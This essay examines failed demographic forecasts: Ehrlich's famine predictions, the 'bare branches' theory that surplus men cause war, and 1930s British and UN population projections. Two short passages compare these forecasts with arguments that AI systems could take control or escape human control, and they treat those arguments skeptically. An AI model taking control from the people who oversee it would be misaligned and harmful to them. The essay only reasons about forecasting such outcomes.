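The worldwide fall in fertility also mattered, but later. It cannot explain why the famines forecast for the 1970s did not happen, because a child not born in 1975 would have eaten very little by 1980. Better harvests prevented those famines, and in the longer run smaller families meant that harvests did not have to keep doubling every 37 years.

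Part of this response was already visible in 1968. Ehrlich spent several pages on the new seeds and called them the program most likely to reduce the famines. He reported that farmers had planted about 16 million acres with new varieties in the 1967–68 season, that the area might double within a year, and that West Pakistan expected a wheat crop about 10 percent above its record. He quoted Lester Brown, an American agricultural official who hoped for an agricultural revolution in Asia. Family size had also fallen in Japan, and growth had slowed in Taiwan and South Korea, but Ehrlich called it foolish to expect the same in the rest of Asia, in Africa or in Latin America.

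Nobody yet knew how well the new varieties would resist pests after ten years in the field, and William Paddock, a plant pathologist, thought India was gambling by planting so much untested wheat. Nobody knew that the world's population growth rate was at or just past its peak, because it takes years of data to tell a peak from a temporary fluctuation. As late as 1971, Ehrlich saw "no sign" that most poor countries were moving toward smaller families.

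He therefore had good reason to be unsure, and parts of the book show that he was. He wrote that nobody could yet judge the true potential of the new grains, and that it would be wise to plan on the pessimistic estimates until the grains were proven. This is reasonable planning advice, because a government that prepares for a bad harvest and gets a good one loses little. But in the prologue he presented this cautious assumption as a forecast, writing that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". The error was mainly in the response step, where he identified the right remedy but underestimated its effect, and the certainty step made it much worse.

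His best case was also worse than what happened. He wrote that if the optimists were right, the misery of 1968 would go on for perhaps two more decades, and if the pessimists were right, there would be massive famines, certainly by the early 1980s.

### The defense of Ehrlich

Ehrlich complained for decades that people quoted his scenarios as predictions. The Population Bomb has three, each a short story about the next fifteen years or so. One ends with Chinese nuclear devices exploding off the West Coast and more than 100 million Americans dead, and another with a world war that leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. In the one he called cheerful, as many as half a billion people starve. He told his readers that these were possibilities, not predictions, which is a fair answer to anyone who counts the world war as a failed prediction.

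*The Population Bomb* forecast famines unconditionally. Its prologue says that people will starve "in spite of any crash programs", which rules out reading it as a warning of what would happen unless somebody acted. The chapter on food says that the scale of the famines is hard to guess, "But there will be famines." Even the disclaimer before the scenarios says that they describe the kinds of disasters that "will occur". The Ehrlichs later conceded, in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *The Population Bomb*, that the scenarios were "way off, especially in their timing".

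The same few words also rule out the defense that the warning prevented the famines. Whether it did is a separate historical question. But Ehrlich had said that no program could prevent the deaths, so if a program did prevent them, his statement was false.

Ehrlich's defenders have a stronger case on hunger. In the late 1960s about one person in four, or nearly 900 million people, did not have enough to eat. A United Nations report in 2010 counted 925 million, so the share had fallen by about half but the number had not fallen. A historian writing in The Conversation in 2018 noted that malnutrition still killed about 8,500 young children a day, or 3.1 million a year. Ehrlich put the deaths in 1968 at 3.5 million, mostly of children, when the world had less than half as many people. He was right about the hunger of his time, but he expected it to get much worse, and instead the risk to each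 person slowly fell by more than half.

A more serious defence of Ehrlich points to the environment. Nater (2026), in *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death*, writes for Population Connection, an advocacy group that Ehrlich helped to found. She concedes that the famine forecast failed and that the book deserves criticism for its openness to coercion. In her view, Ehrlich's mistake was to expect population growth to kill people within a decade, when it harmed nature instead. Modern farming is a leading cause of deforestation, water shortage, pollution and species loss, and it adds to climate change. Ehrlich raised this concern himself in 1968, writing that environmental damage might eventually cause more deaths than any food shortage. He pointed to pests that had grown resistant to pesticides and to a 15 percent rise in carbon dioxide, though he could not say whether the climate would warm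 or cool.

The forecast of environmental damage rests on a different trend and describes a different harm from the forecast of famine, so it needs its own test. Evidence that fertilizer has poisoned rivers supports what Ehrlich wrote about rivers, but not his claim that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. Defending one forecast by pointing to the success of another leaves no way to show that the author was wrong.

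A related defense is that the disaster has only been put off. Borlaug himself said in his 1970 Nobel lecture that the new crops had given humanity "a breathing space" of about three decades, and that the gain would not last unless people had fewer children. People did have fewer children, and the three decades ended a quarter of a century ago. United Nations demographers expect the population to peak around 2080 at a little over 10 billion, about a quarter above today's total, whereas in 1968 it was on course to double. Disaster could still come through climate change or exhausted soils. The journalist who interviewed Ehrlich for Air & Space had reported on agriculture for twenty years and met many researchers who shared his worry about the environmental cost, but he could not recall one who thought failure was guaranteed or even probable.

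Some of the criticism after Ehrlich's death went too far. Bauch sees a basic flaw in the book because the population was growing through lower death rates, which he takes as a sign that the limits to population were already receding. But death rates can fall without any increase in the food supply. In Ehrlich's main example, Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), spraying against malarial mosquitoes began in 1946 and the death rate halved in less than a decade. His fear that medicine would outpace farming was therefore coherent. Events proved it wrong, but nobody could have refuted it from the death rates alone.

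### Right about the quantity, wrong about its effect

Ehrlich's case shows that a forecast can be right about a trend and wrong about its effect. He predicted that there would soon be far more people, and there were. He also predicted that food could not keep up, which required forecasting what plant breeders, farmers, traders and governments would do over the next ten years. His excellent evidence for population growth was not evidence about wheat. The doubling times in the early pages make the whole book seem mathematical, but its conclusion depends on a judgment about agriculture that is unrelated to most of the arithmetic.

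Even the famous scene that opens the first chapter has this fault. Ehrlich describes a taxi ride through a packed Delhi slum in 1966 and says he has known the feel of overpopulation ever since. He attributed the crowding to overpopulation, but Delhi then had about 2.8 million people and Paris about 8 million. Sunita Narain, who heads an environmental research center in Delhi, told Air & Space that most of the city's new residents in those years had come from the countryside, drawn by the promise of factory jobs.

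Someone who concludes that AI systems will take control because they will become far more capable makes the same jump. But a good response can achieve more in some cases than in others. A farmer who planted the new wheat earned more within a season, whatever his neighbors did. If a variety failed, he lost one crop and could try another the next year, and in the meantime grain could come from abroad. Millions of people could each reduce the danger a little, and each had a private reason to do it. Ehrlich's failure is a reason to look for remedies of that kind before believing in a disaster, but it doesn't show that every danger has them.

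## Surplus men and war: the bare-branches forecast

Ehrlich's famine forecast failed mainly because of one judgment, that harvests could not keep up with population. The forecast that the political scientists Hudson and den Boer (2002) made in *A Surplus of Men, A Deficit of Peace* depended on several uncertain judgments in a row. They argued that Asian parents who aborted daughters were creating a generation of men who could never marry, that many of these men would turn to crime and unrest, and that governments would respond with repression or war. They expanded the article into a book, *Bare Branches*, in 2004. The title translates a Chinese expression for men who cannot find wives, the branches of a family tree that will bear no fruit.

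### From missing daughters to war

Parents in much of China and India have long preferred sons. By custom a son supports his parents in old age and performs the rites after their deaths, while a daughter joins her husband's family and may take a costly dowry with her. Until the 1980s, parents who refused to raise a daughter abandoned, neglected or killed her. Ultrasound scans then let parents learn the sex of a fetus, and many aborted girls, even after both countries outlawed sex-selective abortion.

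Where women are scarce, they can choose husbands with better prospects, so the poorest and least educated men go without wives. Hudson and den Boer expected these men to drift between jobs and live among other bachelors. They cited an estimate that unmarried men between 24 and 35 are about three times as likely as married men of the same age to murder another man. They also cited evidence that testosterone falls when men marry, and experiments in which groups of men took bigger risks than the members would have taken alone.

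A government with many surplus men can fight them, let them kill each other, put them to work on dangerous dams and railways, or send them away as settlers or soldiers. A ruler who fears them at home may prefer to lose them in a foreign war.

The evidence for this last step came from history. In the Huai-pei region of northern China, flood, drought or locusts struck every three or four years in the early 1800s. Families killed newborn daughters, and the region ended up with 129 men for every 100 women. Unemployed bachelors smuggled salt, joined bandit gangs and in 1855 united into an army, the Nien, which had perhaps 100,000 men at its peak. The imperial government had to modernize its army before it could defeat them in 1868. In medieval Portugal, younger sons of the nobility inherited nothing, could not marry and roamed in armed bands. King João I, who had taken the throne with their help,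 sent them to fight in North Africa. By the middle of the sixteenth century, almost a quarter of adult noblemen were dying in wars. The article also covers China's fighting monks and secret brotherhoods, which recruited poor bachelors through boxing exhibitions and sometimes rebelled.

These cases show that bachelors took part in the violence, but not how much the shortage of women contributed to it. In Huai-pei, hunger drove families to kill daughters and could also have driven young men to banditry, whatever their chances of marriage. High sex ratios were common in China for long periods without a rebellion on the scale of the Nien. Peasant families in the northeast killed between a fifth and a quarter of all girls in the century after 1774, according to research that Hudson and den Boer cite. Estimating the effect of the shortage would require comparing a region that rebelled with regions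 that had equally high sex ratios and did not rebel.

Hudson and den Boer compared surplus men to dry wood, which cannot start a fire but makes one bigger. They did not claim that surplus men cause wars, and they pointed out that Rwanda's sex ratio was normal in 1994, the year of its genocide. They said their analysis "does not lend itself to precise prediction", but their predictions were fairly definite. They wrote that China was unlikely to become a full democracy, that democracy in India would be in trouble and ethnic violence there would increase, and that India and Pakistan were unlikely to settle their conflict over Kashmir peacefully. They were more hesitant about Taiwan, where deterrence might hold, but noted that China might have close to 40 million young men "to spare" in twenty years. Hudson went further in an interview for *A Dangerous Surplus of Sons?* (The Chronicle of Higher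 Education, 2004), saying that in 2020 China might think "it would be worth it to have a very bloody battle".

### How many surplus men

Hudson and den Boer projected that in 2020 China would have 29 to 33 million surplus men aged 15 to 34, and India 28 to 32 million aged 15 to 35. For China, they started with the sex ratio at birth in each five-year period from 1985 to 2004, which ranged from 111 to 118 boys per 100 girls. They used a life table, which gives the share of newborns who survive to each age, to estimate how many of these men and women would be alive in 2020, then subtracted the women from the men. The lower and upper figures for China reflect two ways of setting the survival rates. For India, they used two sex ratios, about 110 and 112. They called the results conservative because a Chinese ratio of 120, which some researchers were already reporting, would have given nearly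 40 million.

This trend step was much safer than Ehrlich's forecast of harvests, since most of the people it counted were already alive in 2002. It got the direction right but overestimated the surplus. China's 2020 census found about 17.5 million more men than women between the ages of 20 and 40. The ratio was even more lopsided among teenagers, so the surplus between 15 and 34 was somewhat larger, perhaps 20 million, which is about a third below the lower forecast.

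The gap is larger than it looks, because the reported sex ratio at birth kept rising after the article appeared and reached about 121 in 2004. The likely explanation is that many of the missing girls were alive. Under the one-child policy, some parents who had a daughter and wanted another chance at a son did not register her, and village officials often ignored this. In 2016 Yaojiang Shi and John Kennedy found about 4 million more twenty-year-olds in the 2010 count than births recorded for 1990, and women outnumbered men among the extra people by about a million. They suggested that as many as 25 million women could have gone unrecorded at birth over 25 years. Other demographers dispute that total, but few doubt that late registration was common. Hudson and den Boer had allowed for it in a sentence and correctly judged that the imbalance was real anyway.

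The sex ratio at birth has since moved back toward normal. South Korea's was about 116 boys per 100 girls in 1990 and has been within the normal range since about 2007. China's fell to about 111 by 2020. India's was about 111 in the 2011 census and 108 in a national survey of 2019 to 2021. Hudson said at the book's launch that the surplus of adult men would grow every year and that "nothing's going to change that", according to the Wilson Center's *Is Our Security Threatened by "Too Many Men"?* (2004). That was fair for the two decades she was discussing, because a change in births takes about twenty years to affect the marriage market.

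The number of men who will never marry depends on population growth as well as the size of the surplus, because men usually marry women a few years younger. A growing population has more of these younger women, which eases the shortage, while a shrinking one has fewer, which makes it worse. India's population was growing and China's was shrinking, so Indian men had better marriage prospects than Chinese men despite similar sex ratios.

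### Crime

The best evidence about surplus men concerns crime. Edlund, Li and colleagues, in *Sex Ratios and Crime* (2013), compared 30 Chinese provinces from 1988 to 2004. They measured crime by arrests for violent and property offenses and assigned migrants the sex ratio of their birth province, on the theory that a man from Sichuan who works in Beijing still expects to marry at home. They estimated an elasticity of 3.4, meaning that a 1 percent rise in the sex ratio among people aged 16 to 25 went with a 3.4 percent rise in crime. If men had become more numerous without behaving differently, the elasticity would have been at most about 0.5, because a 1 percent rise in the sex ratio raises the share of men by only about half a percent.

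The sex ratio in this age group rose by 4 percent over the period, from 102 to 106. Multiplying that by 3.4 gives a rise in crime of about 14 percent, while arrests rose by 82 percent. Edlund and colleagues describe the 14 percent as one-seventh of the increase, although their figures come closer to one-sixth. The standard error on one version of the estimate is about 1.8, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to about a third of the rise.

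The result also depends on which controls the calculation includes. Comparing each province with itself over time gives a positive effect. The effect turns negative when the calculation also removes changes common to all provinces in a given year, and becomes positive again only when each province has its own time trend. Edlund and colleagues prefer the last version, chiefly because migration and local economic conditions distort the others. Their reasons are sensible, but an effect that changes sign this easily is weak evidence by itself. One check does support their result, since the sex ratio of young adults had no significant effect on corruption, a crime that older officials commit.

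For *China's Sex Ratio and Crime*, Cameron, Meng and Zhang (2017) interviewed men in a prison in Shenzhen, a manufacturing city in southern China, and compared 712 inmates who had migrated from the countryside with 294 migrants who were not in prison. The men came from 162 prefectures, administrative areas smaller than a province, whose sex ratios ranged from 100 to 149. Inmates tended to come from prefectures with higher ratios. After adjusting for age, schooling, marriage and local conditions, Cameron and colleagues estimated that a rise in the ratio from 107 to 114 increases a man's chance of being in prison by 0.84 percentage points. That is an increase of about 34 percent, since about 2.5 percent of male migrants in the city were in prison. Without the adjustments, the estimated increase was 8 percent. Cameron, Meng and Zhang (2021) published a corrigendum to the final article, which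 appeared in *The Economic Journal* in 2019, so the direction of the effect deserves more trust than its exact size.

They also looked at why crime rises. In a game, the men chose between a certain 45 yuan and an even chance of a larger sum or nothing. Men who grew up among more boys took more risks, and risk-takers were more likely to be in prison. But changes in character explained only about 9 percent of the total effect. Most of the effect came from unmarried men facing a tight marriage market, and it appeared in crimes that pay, such as theft and drug dealing. The sex ratio was not linked to violent or sexual crime. A bride's family might expect an apartment and around 100,000 yuan in cash, and the prisoners reported earning about 252,000 yuan a year more from crime than the free migrants earned from work.

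This only partly matches what Hudson and den Boer predicted. They expected surplus men to take resources by force, but they also expected "senseless, ruthless violence over words, insults, and injured pride". A man who steals to pay a bride price wants to enter the social order, so he has little reason to rebel against it.

The evidence from India concerns murder. In 1981, states with fewer women per man had higher murder rates (a correlation of about 0.7), and later researchers found the same pattern after controlling for poverty, literacy and urbanization. Hudson and den Boer repeated the test with newer data and reported "the same strong relationship", though their result (p = 0.07) misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cameron and colleagues mention a possible confounder in the Indian studies, which is that districts with strongly patriarchal customs may both prefer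 sons and tolerate violence. In that case, the shortage of women would not be the cause of the higher murder rates.

Studies elsewhere differ on whether violence rises with a surplus or a shortage of men. Stone notes in *A Test of an Evolutionary Hypothesis of Violence against Women* that men's aggression toward other men has tended to be higher in societies with too few men. The historian David Courtwright, whose work Hudson and den Boer relied on, found American violence concentrated both on the old frontier, where there was a surplus of men, and in modern inner cities, where prison had removed many men.

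After 2004 the surplus of men in China grew quickly and serious violence fell. Police recorded more than 2 murders per 100,000 people around 2000 and 0.44 in 2024, one of the lowest rates in the world. These figures deserve some suspicion, because Chinese police have strong incentives to report few murders and a high share solved, and they can leave a doubtful death out of the count. But if the true rate had stayed the same, police would now have to be missing more than three-quarters of the murders they used to record, which is hard to believe. Figures for lesser crimes are less reliable and more mixed. According to Cameron and colleagues, total recorded crime was still rising in 2014, and since then theft has declined while telephone and internet fraud has grown.

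The fall in murder shows that any effect of the surplus was small compared with everything else that was changing, though murder might have fallen even faster with a balanced population. As a rough calculation, suppose that four in five men in their late twenties and early thirties would normally be married, that the shortage reduces this to seven in ten, and that bachelors are three times as likely to kill as husbands. Murders by this group would then rise by about 14 percent, and by less if marriage itself explained only part of the difference between bachelors and husbands. Policing, prosperity and an aging population could easily outweigh that increase.

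Families also responded in ways the forecast had not allowed for. Edlund and colleagues cite research suggesting that competition for brides contributed to China's high savings rate. They also found that in places with more men, husbands did more housework and wives had more say over large purchases. A 10 percent rise in the sex ratio narrowed the gap in time spent on chores by 2.3 hours a week. Hudson had told the Chronicle of Higher Education that a woman "cannot leverage her scarcity" because her father or her husband's family controls her life. These results suggest that some women could use their scarcity as leverage, at least within marriage.

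### Unrest and the number of young men

Hudson and den Boer saw China's migrant workers, then between 100 and 150 million people, as the start of the unrest. They reported that about three-quarters of them were men and that migrants accounted for half or more of the crimes in several large cities. They had no data on how many were married but asserted that most would turn out to be single. Their claim that most migrants were men is also disputable, since Edlund and colleagues say that unofficial migrants were more often women. The 2020 census counted about 376 million people living away from their registered homes, far more than the roughly 200 million Hudson and den Boer had expected by about 2010. Strikes and local protests were frequent in those years, but nothing like the Nien rebellion occurred.

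Researchers have tested the effect of age on unrest much more thoroughly than the effect of sex ratios. A *youth bulge* is an unusually large share of young people in the adult population. Urdal (2006), in *A Clash of Generations?*, studied internal armed conflicts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries with larger youth bulges had a higher risk of conflict. In *Population, Resources and Political Violence*, he applied a similar test to 27 Indian states from 1956 to 2002. According to a Wilson Center summary of his results, youth bulges raised the risk of armed conflict, especially where men outnumbered women.

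This is the closest any systematic study comes to supporting Hudson and den Boer on unrest. But it covers conflicts inside a single country, and a few long insurgencies may account for much of the result. Punjab, for years among the Indian states with the highest ratio of men to women, had a major insurgency in the 1980s, before the boys born through ultrasound-aided sex selection were old enough to fight.

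Christian Mesquida and Neil Wiener, two Canadian psychologists, started from the same idea as Hudson and den Boer, that young men fight for the resources that attract wives, but forecast peace. They measured the number of men aged 15 to 29 for every 100 men aged 30 or older. Across 88 countries between 1980 and 1993, a higher ratio went with many more combat deaths. *World Peace, Thanks To Old Men?* (Hanson, 2001) used this relationship to forecast that war casualties might fall by 30 to 50 percent or more per decade. The world average ratio was 84 in 1980 and 62 in 2000, and demographers expected 47 in 2020. Hanson read the data as showing that the typical country's war deaths fall by a factor of two or three for every ten-point drop. He warned, however, that a few countries with very young populations could keep the average high.

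The population did age, but wars did not become steadily less deadly. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that counts deaths in war, recorded more than 200,000 deaths in 2022, the highest toll of the century until then. Many died in Ukraine, which Russia had invaded that February. Both countries have old populations. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that Mesquida's university magazine had quoted him as saying nobody needed to worry about Russia "because their population is static".

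The shared theory leads to opposite forecasts for China. Young Chinese men faced a shortage of wives, which makes violence more likely in Hudson and den Boer's version, but they were also becoming a smaller share of all men, which makes it less likely in Mesquida and Wiener's. Evidence that young bachelors are aggressive supports both forecasts equally, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

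### Governments and wars

Several scholars disputed the link between surplus men and war in 2004 interviews with the Chronicle of Higher Education. Joshua Goldstein, who had written a book on war and gender, said that Hudson and den Boer had picked cases that fit their hypothesis. Melvin Ember, who ran an anthropological archive at Yale, wanted a large random sample of societies with high, low and normal sex ratios. The political scientist Manju Parikh pointed out that many countries with normal ratios also have wars, and that most migrant workers kept close ties with their villages and sent money home. Goldstein also said that modern wars do not use "human waves of 20 million unmarried men", and he thought the theory misread Chinese politics. He argued that China's leaders had stayed in power for 25 years partly by avoiding war, and that the loudest nationalists were students and young professionals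 online.

Hudson replied that skewed sex ratios were too new for the methods her critics wanted, that somebody had to raise the question before others could test it, and that her remarks on foreign policy were speculative but urgent. At the Wilson Center she called the historical cases a "plausibility probe", a way to find out whether a factor is worth taking seriously. Selected cases are reasonable for that purpose, but they can show only that something might happen. The conclusion that the prospects for peace in Asia were getting worse requires some estimate of how often it happens.

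Such estimates are possible. Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021), in *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, checked forecasts that Hegre and others had made in 2011 from a statistical model of many countries. The forecasts were reasonably accurate for 2010 to 2018, more so for major conflicts than for minor ones, though they missed some shifts in conflict between regions. A model of this type is also fitted to data from countries that had no conflict, which a collection of rebellions leaves out.

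In an interview, Hudson named 2020 as a year when China might want a bloody battle. That June, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan Valley, on the two countries' disputed Himalayan border, and twenty Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese soldiers died. Both countries had millions of surplus men, and neither government wanted to look weak, but they negotiated. China has put growing military pressure on Taiwan but has not invaded it. In 2015 its leaders had also announced a cut of 300,000 troops, the opposite of using the army to absorb bachelors.

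The Kashmir forecast came true, in a sense. India and Pakistan have not settled the conflict, and in May 2025 they fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones. But Hudson and den Boer had predicted either a long war of attrition or possibly an open war, so only a peaceful settlement would have counted against them. The two countries had already failed to reach one for more than fifty years, which was reason enough to expect the conflict to continue, without any theory about unmarried men.

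The strongest case for the theory lies outside the countries they studied. According to *A society with too little women — and too many ‘excess men’*, an article from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, Armenia had 120 boys for every 100 girls born in 2000, and Azerbaijan's ratio was also highly unequal. When those boys were twenty, the two countries went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and about 7,000 people died in six weeks. But an earlier war over the same territory, from 1988 to 1994, killed several times as many, and its soldiers were born before parents could use ultrasound to select for boys. The comparison gives no sign that the surplus made the fighting larger, though it should have if surplus men amplify conflict.

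The prediction about democracy did better. Hudson and den Boer had suggested that only authoritarian regimes might be able to govern societies with high sex ratios. China's legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and in 2021 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish group that rates political systems, reclassified India as an electoral autocracy. But governments also became more authoritarian in Hungary and Turkey, where the sex ratio is normal. South Korea and Taiwan count directly against the prediction, because they had large surpluses of boys in the 1990s and remained democracies when those boys grew up.

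Hudson later moved part of the argument away from the sex ratio. In 2017 she and Hilary Matfess argued that rising bride prices help armed groups recruit young men who cannot afford to marry, with Boko Haram in Nigeria among their examples. This can happen even in a country with equal numbers of men and women, and it fits the Shenzhen finding about money better than the earlier argument about male aggression. It explains who joins armed groups but not why states go to war.

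### From bachelors to heads of state

Each step of the forecast depends on decisions by different people. Parents decide whether to have a daughter, single men decide whether to steal, groups of men decide whether to organize, and a few people at the top of a government decide whether to go to war. A study of prisoners in Shenzhen can provide a good deal of information about why young men steal, but even a larger or better one would provide none about how the Chinese leadership weighs the risks of attacking Taiwan.

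Stronger evidence for the early steps of the forecast does little to raise the probability of war, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the surplus of men is real, a 70 percent chance that it raises crime, a 20 percent chance that the crime then grows into unrest the police cannot contain, and a 10 percent chance that a government responds to such unrest with a war. The chance of all four is about 1.3 percent. If new research made the effect on crime certain, the total would rise only to 1.9 percent. The outcome depends mostly on the last two numbers, for which there is hardly any evidence. Arguments that run from an AI system's behavior in a test to a loss of human control have a similar gap in evidence.

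Evidence about an early step in a forecast can affect a later one if both depend on the same mechanism. Cameron and colleagues' study best supports the link between surplus men and crime, but it also slightly weakens the case that such men would form rebel armies, because the prisoners it describes were trying to afford a wedding. Rebellion would have seemed more plausible if they had been violent men with no wish to settle down.

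Evidence for the war step would have to come from governments, such as records of officials discussing war as a way to get rid of young men. For medieval Portugal, Hudson and den Boer could cite a historical study of how the crown dealt with its landless nobles, but for modern China they cited the growth of the People's Armed Police, which handles riots and unrest, to about a million men. That growth is good evidence that China's leaders worried about disorder and responded by hiring more police.

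## Forecasts of too few births: the 1930s and today

Hudson and den Boer could count China's future bachelors because most of them were already alive. Forecasting a population a century ahead requires guessing how many children the next few generations will want. In the 1930s, British experts guessed far too low and warned that Britain might lose almost all its people. Some economists now expect the world's population to start shrinking within about thirty years, and critics can fairly ask whether those economists are repeating the mistake.

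### How a population projection works

Demographers build nearly all projections with the *cohort-component method*. They start with the number of people of each age and sex, move every group forward a few years, subtract the likely deaths at each age, and add or subtract migrants. They work out births from the number of women of each childbearing age. The result becomes the starting point for the next step. The arithmetic is rarely wrong, so errors usually come from the starting count or from the assumptions about births, deaths and migration.

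An imaginary country has 300 people, of whom 120 are under 30, 100 are 30 to 59, and 80 are 60 to 89. To keep the arithmetic simple, each step lasts thirty years, nobody migrates, everyone dies at 90, and half of all children are girls. Women have their children as they move from the youngest group into the middle one. The replacement level is then exactly 2 children per woman. If women have 1.4 children each, the 60 women in the youngest group have 84 children. Thirty years later the country has 84 young people, 120 in the middle group and 100 old people, or 304 in all. The table repeats the calculation for four generations and three levels of fertility.

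| Total population | 1.4 children per woman | 1.7 children per woman | 2 children per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| After 30 years | 304 | 322 | 340 |
| After 60 years | 263 | 309 | 360 |
| After 90 years | 184 | 262 | 360 |
| After 120 years | 129 | 223 | 360 |

Even at 1.4 children per woman, the population grows for a generation, because the large group of young people is having children and moving up into age groups that used to be smaller. Demographers call this *population momentum*, and it can last for decades after fertility falls below the replacement level.

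The fertility assumption matters little at first. Assuming 1.7 children per woman instead of 1.4 changes the projected population by 6 percent after thirty years. After four generations, the population with the higher rate is 73 percent larger, because lower fertility also leaves fewer women to become mothers in each later generation.

### Britain in the 1930s

British couples who married in the 1860s had about six children on average, and those who married in the 1930s had just over two, according to Simons (1973), in *The Development of Population Policy in Britain*. In 1935 a member of Parliament asked the Ministry of Health what the population would be in thirty years if the birth rate kept changing at the same pace. The ministry replied that England and Wales had 28.0 births per 1,000 people in 1904, 23.8 in 1914, 18.8 in 1924 and 14.8 in 1934, but it refused to make a forecast "in the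 manner suggested", according to Hansard (1935), the record of parliamentary debates. It was right to refuse, because a straight line from the 1904 rate through the 1934 rate reaches zero in about 1968. The United Kingdom had 947,000 births that year, according to Ross's *The Great Population Scare*.

Other forecasters were bolder. The statistician Enid Charles, who published *The Twilight of Parenthood* in 1934, projected the population of England and Wales, which was about 40 million in 1931, under several assumptions. If fertility and mortality both kept falling as they had been, the population would drop to 4.4 million by 2035. If both stayed at their early-1930s levels, it would drop to about 19 million. In her mildest variant, which assumed somewhat more births and fewer deaths, it would peak at 43 million in 1975 and fall to 33.6 million by 2035.

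The lowest projection spread most widely. In New Zealand, the Dominion's *British Population* (1937) reported that the population would reach 40,655,000 in 1940 and then shrink to 4,426,000 by 2035. The newspaper included the condition that recent trends would have to continue, but it left out Charles's other projections, one of which was more than seven times as large. Specialists tended to prefer 19 million, and some criticized Charles for suggesting that the population might fall only to 33.6 million. The novelist Aldous Huxley, in a 1934 magazine article that UnHerd quotes, asked whether depopulation in the West would proceed "to the point of extinction or military annihilation".

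Forecasts for much nearer dates failed too. Grace Leybourne's estimates, which the socialist writer Edgar Hardcastle later reviewed, put the population of Great Britain at 39.4 million in 1961. The actual figure was 51.35 million, so her forecast was 23 percent too low after less than thirty years. In 1944 a group of American demographers expected the population of England and Wales to fall from 41.1 million in 1945 to 37.1 million in 1970, according to Kiser's *Population Facts and Policies in Great Britain* (1945). It was nearly 49 million in 1970 and is about 62 million today.

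Family size had already stopped falling when these forecasters projected further decline. A Royal Commission found in 1949 that it had been fairly stable for twenty years, at about 6 percent below the replacement level. Annual figures had made the shortfall look larger. The total fertility rate reflects the births of a single year, so it drops when couples postpone children, even if they later have as many as they planned. In England and Wales it fell to about 1.7 in 1933, during the Depression, but couples who married in that decade went on to have an average of more than two children.

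Births in the United Kingdom then rose during the baby boom, from 825,000 in 1956 to more than a million in 1964. Immigration from overseas became large only in the mid-1950s, so it can explain little of Leybourne's error, but it has mattered much more since then. In the 2021 census, about 10 million of the 59.6 million residents of England and Wales came from abroad. But the other 50 million, some of them the children of immigrants, exceed the highest total in Charles's mildest variant.

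Official forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s made the opposite mistake. Ross collected the United Kingdom projections for the year 2000 from successive editions of the government's statistical yearbook.

| Year of projection | Births in that year | Projected population in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 825,000 | 52.5 million |
| 1960 | 918,000 | 60.3 million |
| 1965 | 998,000 | 74.7 million |
| 1970 | 904,000 | 66.1 million |
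| 1975 | 698,000 | 59.6 million |

The projection rose by 22 million in nine years, while the population grew by 3 million. The statisticians kept adjusting their assumptions to the latest number of births, and from 1959 on they also assumed that births would rise later in the century. When births fell after 1964, they lowered the starting point but still expected a later rise. Simons reports that in 1966, about thirty years after the warnings of 4.4 million, the scientist Joseph Hutchinson proposed that Britain aim for a stable population of 40 million, far below the number then living there.

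The population in 2000 was 59.6 million, exactly as projected in 1975, though this was partly luck. The 1975 edition assumed 972,000 births in 1989, but there were 777,000. It also wrongly assumed that more people would leave the country than arrive, and the two errors pushed the projection in opposite directions.

### The record of United Nations projections

World totals have been much easier to forecast. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared old United Nations (UN) projections with later counts. Every edition from 1958 onward overestimated the world's population in 2000, mainly because fertility in several countries fell faster than expected. The average error was 2.8 percent. The 1958 edition was 3.6 percent too high, and the worst, from 1968, was 7 percent too high. The UN has since raised its estimate for 2000 by about 100 million, which makes these errors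 smaller. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023), which uses the newer estimates, finds that most projections since 1968 came within 1 or 2 percent.

World population is relatively easy to forecast because most people alive today will still be alive in thirty years. Errors for different countries also partly cancel, and mistakes about migration do not affect the world total because every emigrant from one country is an immigrant to another.

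Forecasts for individual countries have only the first of these advantages. Their average error was 4.8 percent five years ahead and 17 percent thirty years ahead. Twenty years ahead, it was 4 percent for countries of 100 million people or more and 19 percent for those under a million. Forecasters correctly predicted whether a country would gain or lose people through migration only 60 percent of the time.

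The published ranges were far too narrow to reflect these errors. The 1995 projections gave low and high variants of the 2005 population for 212 countries, and the actual population fell between them in only about one country in five. The ranges missed so often because the variants differ mostly in the number of births, which after ten years affects only the number of children under ten. A wrong starting count or an unexpected wave of refugees can easily change the total by more. To contain 95 percent of the outcomes, the range would have had to extend about 11 percent above the central figure for a country of a billion people and 45 percent above it for a country of 100,000.

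The blog Do the Math (2024) examined the countries where fertility fell most between 2010 and 2019 and found that the UN had repeatedly failed to foresee the fall. This is a harsh test, because a country where fertility declined as expected was unlikely to be on the list. The National Research Council found a milder bias across all industrial countries, with projected fertility 1.5 percent too high after five years and 4.5 percent too high after twenty. UN projections can also be too low. The Overpopulation Project, which campaigns against population growth, points out in *World population revised upwards again* that the UN's count for mid-2024 was 43 million above its projection from two years earlier. The group calls this a 30 percent error because the UN had expected growth of 144 million, but it is about half a percent of the world's population.

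### South Korea's postponed recovery

The UN's model assumes that fertility far below two will recover somewhat, according to The Economist's *The UN revises down its population forecasts*. A recovery seemed plausible because most people still say they want two or three children, and postponed births should eventually show up in the figures, as they did in Britain. Fertility did recover in some countries, including the Czech Republic, where the total fertility rate rose from about 1.1 in 1999 to 1.8 in 2021, though it has since fallen below 1.4.

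South Korea's government statisticians repeatedly expected a recovery in fertility that did not come. Their projections for 2010 to 2060 put the 2022 fertility rate at 1.37, with a low variant of 1.00, according to Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries*. The actual rate was 0.78. In 2016 they expected a rebound in 2017, and in 2019 they expected one after a low of 0.86 in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Country with Birth Rate '0.7'*. The rate kept falling after both 2017 and 2021.

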